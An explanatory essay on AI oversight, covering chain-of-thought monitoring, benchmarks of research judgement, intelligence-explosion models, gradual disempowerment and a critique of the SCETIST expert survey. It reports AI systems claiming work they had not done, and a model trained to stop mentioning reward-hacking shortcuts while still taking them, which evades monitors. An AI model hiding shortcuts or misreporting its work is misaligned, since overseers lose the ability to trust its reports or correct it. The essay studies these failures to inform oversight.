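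A checker like this needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a way to test the answer without waiting to see what happens. A hospital's staff rota can meet both conditions. Even if a sophisticated program builds the rota, a much simpler one can confirm that nobody works two shifts in a row and that every ward has a qualified nurse, though it can't confirm that the nurses will accept the rota.

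Many important decisions can be only partly checked. A bank can automatically confirm that an order stays within its trading limits, but it can't know whether the order was wise until prices have moved, and even then the result may be luck. A refused loan is harder to check, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The insurer's program decides both whether the policy covers burst pipes, which anyone with the policy can look up, and whether the customer burst the pipe on purpose, which can't be found in any document.

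### Judgement without a checker

Some research decisions get quick feedback from experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem from a pool of 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning its experiments needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its low end puts the model ahead. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

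Models do much worse at judging research before anyone has run an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

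The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* also suspected that neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very little text to reason and could not search the web. The model's score rose to 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

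The researchers' own disagreement is more worrying for oversight. Baig and colleagues put human agreement at only 53 percent before the discussions and the filtering. People who disagree this often about which of two proposals is better can't reliably tell whether a machine has chosen well. A test of this kind also couldn't reveal a model with better judgement than the experts, because the model would lose marks wherever the experts were wrong.

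Scientific papers contain both checkable claims and matters of judgement. Inc. Russia reported on a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they had not done. Some papers also gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs, which anyone with access to the logs can verify. Scientific quality cannot be checked against a log, and human scientists agreed with the AI judge's assessments of it only about two-thirds of the time.

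### Reading the system's reasons

If people can't check a decision, they can try to check the reasoning that led to it. Many current AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other programs to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

Training can weaken this link, as Google showed in a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The company analysed a small training run, not part of any product, that penalised the model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, meaning ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. By the end of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 percent less often. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts had become 26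 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, and nothing suggests it took fewer. A monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 89 percent of the shortcuts at the start of training and 64 percent at the end. An overseer who only counted mentions would have thought the model was improving.

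Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Intending to avoid it may not be enough, however. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of one model's chains of thought to the part of training that assigns rewards. The error also affected two earlier models, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

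A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when it isn't penalised. In an April 2025 experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

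Showing a reviewer more of a system's reasoning can also make it miss more violations. The UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of actions that an older model, GPT-6 Astra, took during a simulation. The reviewer missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation. When the institute added the older model's full chain of thought, it missed 51 percent. OpenAI published the result but did not explain it or give the number of records. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. If so, a company can't make up for a shortage of human reviewers simply by having one of its models check another.

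### Which kinds of superiority threaten control

A system can outdo people in several ways, and some of them hardly threaten human control. SCETIST, however, compared a system's sophistication with human analytic capacity as if each were a single quantity.

Speed and volume are dangerous mainly when harm spreads faster than people can repair it. If an insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses ten, the insurer can correct many of those refusals without reviewing every claim, because customers will complain. Customers don't complain when the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, so those errors can accumulate for years.

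A system that is better than people at finding answers poses little threat if they can specify exactly what they want and an independent checker can test the answer before anyone acts on it. Claude's reviewers did not have to trust it, even though its mathematics went beyond what they understood. The remaining danger is that people specify the wrong thing, so an answer passes the check without being what they wanted.

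Superior judgement is more dangerous, because often only human opinion can confirm that it is superior. As the system improves, it becomes more sensible for people to defer to it, and they get less practice at noticing when they shouldn't. An inferior system can cause the same problem if it makes decisions faster than experts can discuss them, since nobody will know that it is inferior.

The greatest threat comes from a system that is better at passing review than its overseers are at reviewing. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Reviewers who check a random sample will still see 2 percent of the system's errors, but training that rewards approved decisions favours the errors they fail to recognise. Google's small run is an early example. The usual response to poor results is more training against the same check, which would make the problem worse.

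In SCETIST's hopeful scenario, people keep up with the systems by increasing their own capacity, partly through brain–computer interfaces. A good checker can keep people in control without increasing their capacity, but only for decisions that can be checked against an exact standard. For other decisions, people have to limit how much damage a bad one can do before they notice it, and keep enough ways to respond when they do.

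## One sudden event or a long process

Overseers who fall a little further behind a system each year can hire staff, buy checking tools or restrict what the system may do, but they probably have no time for any of this if they fall behind within a week. The two best-known accounts of how people might lose control differ mainly in how fast it happens. In I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", machines that design better machines quickly leave people behind. In a newer account, gradual disempowerment, people hand over work and decisions over many years, and nobody can say exactly when they lost control.

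### Good's argument

Good's first premise, that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, assumes a lot, because the machine has to be better than people at everything. A program that can only trade shares, however well, could not start an intelligence explosion.

He then argues that this machine could design a better one. This follows if the first machine was the best that people could design, because it designs better than people do and so could improve on their best design. Its successor could then repeat the process.

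Repeated redesign alone does not produce an explosion, however. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent more capable, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never end, but no machine in the series is even 22 percent more capable than the original. For an explosion, more intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called a "proportionality thesis" in his 2010 paper on the singularity. Each redesign must also come soon enough to matter, and someone has to give the machine the chips, electricity and permission to carry it out.

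### How strong the feedback must be

A simple equation captures the feedback in Good's argument:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here, I stands for the machines' ability to do AI research, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the general pace, which depends on things like money, chips and human researchers. The exponent k describes how strongly the machines' current ability speeds up further progress. Doubling I multiplies the rate of progress by 2^k, so progress becomes four times as fast if k is 2, twice as fast if k is 1, and about 1.4 times as fast if k is 0.5. If people did all the research, k would be 0 and I would grow by the same amount every year.

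Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. For any k other than 1, the solution is:

I(t) = [1 + (1 − k)·c·t]^(1/(1 − k))

If k is 2, this simplifies to 1/(1 − 0.5t), which grows without limit as t approaches 2 years. The first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If k is 1, the solution is e^(0.5t), which is ordinary exponential growth that doubles every 1.4 years. If k is 0.5, the solution is (1 + 0.25t)², which also grows forever, but each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before.

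| k | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | – |

If k is above 1, the path reaches infinity after 1/((k − 1)·c) years, which is 20 years for k = 1.1. But after one year, the path for k = 1.1 is only about 1 percent above the path for k = 1, which is steady exponential growth. Early data would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish an explosion from steady growth.

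No real quantity becomes infinite, so k can stay above 1 only until something else limits progress. The easiest improvements may come first, leaving harder ones for later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how tasks that are hard to automate could hold research back as they take up more of the researchers' time, and how a shortage of computing power could matter more once other bottlenecks ease. If a research project takes 80 days of programming and 20 days of waiting for a model to train, agents that program ten times as fast cut it from 100 days to 28. Even agents that program instantly would need the 20 days of training, so the project could go at most five times as fast, unless the agents also found a way to train models with less computing.

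### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Estimating k requires comparing the rate of progress at two levels of I while everything else stays the same. If doubling I doubled the rate of progress, k would be 1. But AI companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers, which raises c. If the rate doubled only because a company had also bought more chips, the true k would be 0.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

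Part of the increase may come from the choice of tasks. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well, but it would understate the improvement if they began delegating harder work. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, Codex.

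These results make it likely that k is above 0, because machines now do part of the work that improves machines. They do not show whether k is above 1, because they measure the agents' work and not how much that work speeds up the improvement of models. The two measures can differ greatly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions. That could still be a big effect, but it is much less than eightfold, and it applies to individual researchers rather than the progress of the whole company.

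A dramatic acceleration appears in data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

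In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI attributes this change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, even though it looks like the start of an explosion. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly explains that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect almost at once. In the equation, this would be a jump in c, which could happen with any k. However, OpenAI also says that AI has already made meaningful contributions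 to the design of its newest models, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Loss is also a poor substitute for I because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports some figures from Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

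Determining k from even a perfect record of loss would require a way to convert loss into research ability. Suppose, for illustration, that loss was proportional to 1/I. With k at 2, loss would fall in a straight line until I became infinite in year 2, so the graph would not bend even during an explosion.

Broader measures have changed less. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR is trying to explain why the loss data break their trend when two broad capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. These indexes are also hard to convert into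 research ability. A steady rise suggests a k of 0 if each point represents the same added amount of research ability, but a k of 1 if each point multiplies that ability by the same factor.

The best evidence for strong feedback comes from Anthropic. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that the company's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length and agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up a year later. Since the doubling, each company's progress has looked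 roughly steady on the Epoch index, whereas a k well above 1 should produce repeated speed-ups.

METR has also tried to measure research productivity directly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, and that the agents tested were better value only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300. The best agent, Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1.5 percent. Newer models are stronger, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since beaten human experts at choosing experiments in Sherburn's test. A series of such contests, each with a fixed task and budget, would come much closer to measuring k than counts of completed tasks do.

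### Losing control a little at a time

People might lose control even if k stays well below 1. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental progress in AI could permanently deprive humanity of its influence, even if no AI tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people in order to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

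People influence what the economy produces through their spending, and they earn the money they spend because others need their work. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of the American economy, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff and close human supervision will lose business to companies that don't. As wages shrink, so does people's influence. The decline may be hard to foresee, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. People who expect a machine to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which makes the machine harder to do without.

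Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems produce, select and spread most ideas, a harmful one could thrive without human followers. People might enjoy more art and entertainment than ever and still have little say in how their culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before but have little influence within modern states.

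Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which helped bring about public education and wider political rights. A general strike would soon drain a treasury funded by taxes on wages. If a government relied on taxes on AI companies instead, a strike would barely affect its revenue. It could keep holding elections, but it would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Voters could try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public opinion. A country or firm that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people would stop the process even if they noticed it, and write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

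Every AI system in this account could obey its owner throughout. A bank's directors might keep full control of their trading program while the bank's customers, as citizens, lost the ability to set and reach goals together. Aligning individual systems with their owners' wishes would not be enough to prevent this loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a loss as a build-up of smaller disruptions with no single agent or defining event behind it, and concludes that much of the work of managing it must happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

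### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this account leaves out how people would respond. He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, job losses weaken workers, who then lose more jobs. In reality, job losses also lead to strikes, new parties and new laws, which can slow or reverse the trend.

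Workers have resisted new technology before, which supports at least Jedlička's claim that there will be resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier automation. Other people will have reasons to defend AI, because they work for AI companies or depend emotionally on the systems. Jedlička therefore expects conflict between organised camps rather than a united public.

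Countries will also react differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government can restrict the technology more directly. Jedlička therefore thinks the path to the global, permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more likely to branch, reverse or break than to run smoothly in one direction.

The break might even come before the technology that people fear. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Expecting machines to take over could have the opposite effect, since people may act in time to prevent it.

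Resistance does not always work, though. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. He also grants that events might follow the gradual account for years before unrest interrupted them. His critique therefore weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth much more than the claim that people could end up powerless. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the timing of resistance would matter a great deal. A strike is a serious threat while employers still need the strikers, but people may not feel strongly enough to strike until after their labour has stopped being needed.

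### Preparing for an event, correcting a process

If control could disappear suddenly, most of the useful work has to be done beforehand. In the model with k at 2, I reaches 10 after 1.8 years and becomes infinite about ten weeks later. A parliament that waited for the tenfold increase before drafting a law would almost certainly be too late. The rules, the trained staff and the means of shutting systems down would already have to exist, and someone would have to decide in advance what should trigger their use.

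Choosing that trigger in advance is difficult because people must prepare for something they have never seen. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, before reaching them. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, before the more capable o3.

A long process gives people time to try a policy, see what happens and correct it, but no obvious moment to start. If labour's share of American income fell from 60 percent by one percentage point a year, no single year would look like an emergency, but after 20 years the share would be 40 percent, and workers would have lost much of the bargaining power they needed to change course. Governments could address this by choosing a threshold now. For example, a law might start paying citizens a share of AI profits as soon as labour's share fell below 50 percent, while voters still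 had enough influence to pass and defend it.

If Jedlička is right, governments also need policies that would still work after a sudden change. A retraining programme designed for 20 years of steady job losses would be of little use in a country that banned the systems in the third year, or in one where displaced workers no longer trusted the government that ran the programme.

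## How the SCETIST study turned expert judgement into forecasts

A government needs some idea of when machines will start to outdo the experts who are supposed to check them, whether it is preparing for a sudden loss of control or correcting a slow one. SCETIST tried to estimate the timing by asking experts for numbers.

The European Regional Development Fund partly funded SCETIST through a Polish innovation programme that reserved money for foresight research. Many Polish institutions ran such projects between 2008 and 2013 to choose technology priorities for particular industries, as Skulimowski (2018) explains in *Perspektywy rozwoju wybranych technologii społeczeństwa informacyjnego do roku 2025*. Andrzej Skulimowski, a decision scientist at AGH University in Kraków and at the Progress & Business Foundation, also edited SCETIST's final report. The project team combined an expert survey,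 11 panel discussions, and counts of publications, patents and web content, then ranked technologies by their potential and their economic and social importance. From 2013 to 2016 the foundation ran a follow-up programme to help companies and public bodies apply the results.

The survey served industrial policy at least as much as any concern about control, and many of its forecasts were about markets. For example, respondents expected 27.5 percent of Polish mobile-phone users to have decision-support software on their phones in 2025, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points.

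### Two rounds and an update

The survey had three parts. By the second round, they contained 18 questions on general technological and economic trends, 166 on expert and decision-support systems, and 27 on quantum computing, or 211 in all. This exceeds the usual length of 20 to 200 questions that the organisers themselves give in *Expert Delphi Survey as a Cloud-Based Decision Support Service* (Skulimowski, 2017). Experts chose the parts that matched their knowledge and could skip questions within them.

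The first two rounds took place in 2012 and 2013. After the project ended, the same participants answered the same questions again in a 2016 update round. *Visions of a Future Research Workplace Arising from Recent Foresight Exercises* (Skulimowski, 2021) reports results for four dates. The figures for 2020, 2025 and 2030 are forecasts. Respondents estimated the 2015 figures in retrospect during the update round, although 2015 was still in the future during the first two rounds.

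More than 100 people took part, but only 43 to 48 answered the questions on how expert systems, knowledge bases and decision-support systems would merge. That section had 36 questions, and the 2021 chapter gives the results of five. For each date, respondents gave a percentage as a whole number from 0 to 100.

### Weighting the answers

The SCETIST study gave some answers more weight than others. Respondents said how certain they were of each answer, and the software converted this to a number from 0 ("I don't know") to 1 (complete certainty). Respondents also rated their own credibility, and the software added a competence score based on their publications, research projects and participation in earlier surveys.

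If an expert with a combined weight of 1 answers 20 percent and another with a combined weight of 0.5 answers 60 percent, the weighted mean is (1 × 20 + 0.5 × 60) / 1.5, or about 33 percent, compared with an ordinary mean of 40 percent.

In practice the weights hardly mattered. On most questions, Skulimowski found no significant difference between the weighted and unweighted statistics. He concluded that the experts were about equally able to estimate the future, but the arithmetic supports only a weaker conclusion:

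weighted mean = ordinary mean + cov(weights, answers) / mean weight

The covariance, cov, is positive if people with high weights tend to give high answers and negative if they tend to give low ones. When it is close to zero, the weighted and unweighted means are nearly the same. The result therefore suggests that confident, well-published respondents did not tend to give higher or lower figures than the rest. They may all have been equally good or bad at forecasting.

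In the 2017 paper, Skulimowski claimed more strongly that weighting had made the results more credible and brought the experts to a consensus sooner. Weighting may have sped up consensus, but he could not have checked whether it made the forecasts more accurate, because the dates for most of them had not yet arrived. For each question, the chapter also uses either the weighted or the unweighted version, whichever has the smaller standard deviation at most of the dates. This was the weighted version for four of the five questions. The rule favours agreement, so it would also favour weights that happened to give dissenting experts little influence.

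### Measuring agreement

A few extreme answers can inflate a standard deviation, so the analysis also used two ranges that ignore the extremes. The interquartile range measures the spread of the middle 50 percent of the answers. The interquintile range measures the spread of the middle 60 percent, which makes it the stricter test.

To compare questions, the analyst divides either range by the span of all the answers, after removing outliers. If the answers run from 5 to 85 percent and the interquintile range is 20 points, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. A ratio below a certain threshold counts as consensus. The chapter gives no threshold values, and the 2017 paper advises setting them empirically, so a reader can see how closely the experts agreed but not whether that agreement counted as consensus.

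An average can also hide a split between two groups of experts, so the study used Hartigans' dip test, which measures how far a set of answers is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. If the test indicated more than one peak, the software sorted the answers into clusters. A second test, Shapiro–Wilk, checked whether the answers followed a bell curve, which would also suggest a single peak.

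The analysis found only one cluster of answers for each of the five published questions at each of the four dates. This is limited evidence that the experts were united, because with about 45 answers, two overlapping groups can easily look like one.

### Question 11.9

The SCETIST question most directly relevant to the singularity was about "global expert systems". An expert system is software that uses stored knowledge to answer questions in a particular field. In SCETIST's global version, many connected sources of knowledge answer queries as one system. A source that can answer only part of a query passes the rest to others, then merges their replies with its own.

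Question 11.9 asked what share of problems and queries such a system would solve more adequately than human experts. These are the answers, in percent except for the first row:

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 46 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Weighted mean | 14.5 | 23.1 | 31.7 | 45.8 |
| Weighted standard deviation | 9.4 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| Weighted median | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
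| First quintile | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Fourth quintile | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Interquartile range | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Interquintile range | 15 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The typical expert thus expected the machines' share to grow by ten percentage points every five years. This regular increase may mean that many respondents extended a simple trend in round numbers instead of estimating each date separately. The mean is above the median at every date because some respondents gave much higher figures than the rest. For 2030, at least a fifth of the weighted answers were 60 percent or more, and at least a fifth were 25 percent or less.

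### The year 2037

None of the four means reaches 50 percent, so the experts as a group did not expect global expert systems to win on most problems by 2030. To estimate when they would, Skulimowski fitted a logistic curve to the answers, which rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. He obtained the year 2037 and wrote that it could count as a kind of singularity, "however, in a limited sense".

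The chapter does not print the fitted curve, but a reader can fit one to the published means. If p is the share and the ceiling is 100 percent, a logistic curve has the form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k·(t − t₀)

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50 percent, so t₀ is the year in which the machines draw level. For the four means, the log-odds are −1.776, −1.202, −0.770 and −0.168. An ordinary least-squares line through them rises by 0.105 a year and passes through −0.979 at 2022.5, the middle of the period. It therefore reaches zero 0.979/0.105 ≈ 9.3 years later, in late 2031, or roughly 2032. The same calculation with the medians gives 2032.7.

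Even without a fitted curve, the published means suggest that 2037 is late for the mean to reach 50. The mean rises by 14 points between 2025 and 2030, or 2.8 a year, which leaves it 4.2 points short of 50. It would take until 2037 to get there only if growth slowed abruptly to 0.6 points a year.

The gap could arise because Skulimowski set the threshold higher than half. The line fitted to the means reaches 63 percent in 2037, so a stricter definition of "the majority" would produce a date close to his. He may also have used answers from another round, or a method that gives some dates more weight. It is harder to believe that the gap arises from a logistic curve that levels off below 100 percent because people will always be better at some problems. With the same fitting method, the ceiling would have to be only about 52 or 53 percent to delay the crossing until 2037.

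The 2017 paper suggests another possible explanation. For questions about the probability that an event will have happened by certain dates, the survey software offers logistic curves and calculates the expected year of the event from the curve. Question 11.9 asks about a share of problems, not a probability, but an analyst could apply the same procedure to it. Treating the fitted shares as probabilities and averaging over all possible dates after 2015 gives an expected year of about 2036. This comes closer than the other explanations that keep a 100 percent ceiling and an ordinary majority, but nothing in the chapter confirms that this method was used.

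The five-year gap is smaller than the disagreement among the experts. A line fitted to the first quintile, which represents the more sceptical respondents, reaches 50 percent in about 2038, while a line fitted to the fourth quintile reaches it in about 2027. A fair summary of question 11.9 would be a range from the late 2020s to the late 2030s, which still leaves out the most extreme fifth on each side.

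### What the experts were counting

The unit in question 11.9, "problems and queries", is too vague to support a precise date. If a pharmacy receives 90 questions a day about opening hours and ordinary doses, and 10 about whether a patient can safely combine several drugs, a program that outperforms the pharmacist only on the easy questions does better on 90 percent of all questions. But if the pharmacist spends most of his day on the hard ones, the program does better on less than half of his work. Respondents had to decide whether to measure by number of questions, hours or importance, so two people who agreed about the technology could have answered 90 percent and 20 percent.

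The range of problems was also unclear. Question 11.8 asked what share of internet users' queries "of all kinds" people would try to answer online, and its examples included spelling and translation as well as legislation. If respondents had these examples in mind when answering question 11.9, they were comparing human experts with something close to a search engine.

The question may not have compared machines with people, because Skulimowski defines a global expert system as connected sources of knowledge "regardless of whether they are human, artificial, animal, or hybrid". A doctor who answers queries through the network is part of the system. If three connected specialists and a database give a patient a better answer than one family doctor, the global expert system has outperformed the doctor, even though people did most of the thinking.

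Another question in the same section suggests that respondents pictured different systems for different questions. Question 11.3 asked them to imagine a successor to Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers to factual questions, which could give an informed reply to virtually anything. It asked how much of the information on the web such a system could process. For 2015, at least 60 percent of the weighted answers were zero. Yet in at least 80 percent of the weighted answers to question 11.9, global expert systems were already better than human experts on 5 percent or more of problems in 2015. Almost the same number of people answered both questions, so unless they were largely different people, many said that the system could process nothing on the web but already outperformed experts. They probably pictured a future universal system in the first case and existing specialised software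 in the second.

The survey's unit also does not reflect whether people can check the answers, although control depends heavily on this. A program that won on a million easily checked queries would score far higher than one that won on a handful of judgements nobody can check.

### Agreement without accuracy

The respondents chose which questions to answer. This probably kept out people who knew nothing about expert systems, but it also favoured people who worked on them. These specialists may have been more hopeful about their field than outsiders, but they may equally have been more sceptical, because they knew how often the software failed. The competence score could not correct for either bias, since it gave more weight to people with publications and projects in the area. The published statistics cannot show which effect was stronger, because the study had no comparison group of outsiders.

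A larger panel would not have solved this problem, because adding respondents makes an average more stable but does not correct an error caused by a mistaken assumption they all share. FISTERA, an earlier online Delphi survey about information technology in the European Union, drew more than 500 experts, according to Miles and Popper's *Information Society Technologies and Europe's Objectives* (2008). SCETIST received about 45 answers per question, which is still more than the 20 that the 2017 paper recommends for engineering subjects.

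Something like this may have happened with question 11.8. The experts expected people to take 61 percent of their queries online in 2025 and 72 percent in 2030. The answers formed a single cluster, and the interquartile range narrowed from 32.5 points for 2015 to 20 for 2030, so the experts seemed to agree more about the distant future than about the present. Later research that Skulimowski cites put the share above 90 percent for both years, whereas at least four in five of the original respondents had answered 70 percent or less for 2025. The two sets of figures can hardly both be right, but the later ones were also estimates made in advance, so they do not prove the first panel wrong.

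Another forecast was more accurate. The experts surveyed expected 1.6 zettabytes (1.6 billion terabytes) of information to be available online in 2020, and Skulimowski compares this with an internet estimate of 2 zettabytes for 2019. He considers the difference small, and in absolute terms it is, but the starting point in 2013 was already 1.3 zettabytes. If all three figures measure the same thing, the experts forecast growth of 0.3 zettabytes over seven years, less than half the estimated 0.7 zettabytes added in the first six.

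Skulimowski did not treat consensus as the main purpose of the exercise, although it was the main aim of the Delphi method when researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s, as Paliwoda (1983) writes in *Predicting the Future Using Delphi*. Paliwoda explains this aim by saying that in a field with no correct answers, a consensus of opinion is "an acceptable second choice". This reasoning suits a question about what a company's priorities should be better than a forecast, which eventually has a correct answer if the question is clear enough.

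Skulimowski thinks consensus need not be the ultimate goal of a Delphi survey. If the answers split into clusters, the experts may have relied on different sources of information, and the organisers can develop a scenario from each cluster. SCETIST's own scenarios drew on the full set of survey answers. If the answers form a single, widely spread cluster, he takes this to mean that the experts agree something will happen but are very uncertain when. Question 11.9 fits this description fairly well. Nearly everyone expected the machines' share to grow, but the middle 60 percent of the answers for 2030 ranged from 25 to 60 percent.

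The 2017 paper goes further and defines the main aim of Delphi research as detecting unexpected developments that perhaps only a few knowledgeable people foresee. On that view, the most valuable answers to question 11.9 may have come from the one-fifth of the panel who expected global expert systems to be better at 60 percent or more of problems by 2030. The 2021 chapter averages their answers with the rest and gives none of their reasons, so policymakers reading it could not judge whether this minority knew something the others had missed.

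## The three SCETIST scenarios and how they have fared

SCETIST also used its survey answers to build scenarios, which can preserve possibilities that are lost in an average. The team began with "elementary scenarios", each a single sequence of developments and decisions that fitted the trends in the data. It discarded the sequences that sensible people would not bring about and merged the rest into a few main scenarios. It used this method for subjects as different as online learning, quantum computing and autonomous decision systems.

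### From many sequences to three scenarios

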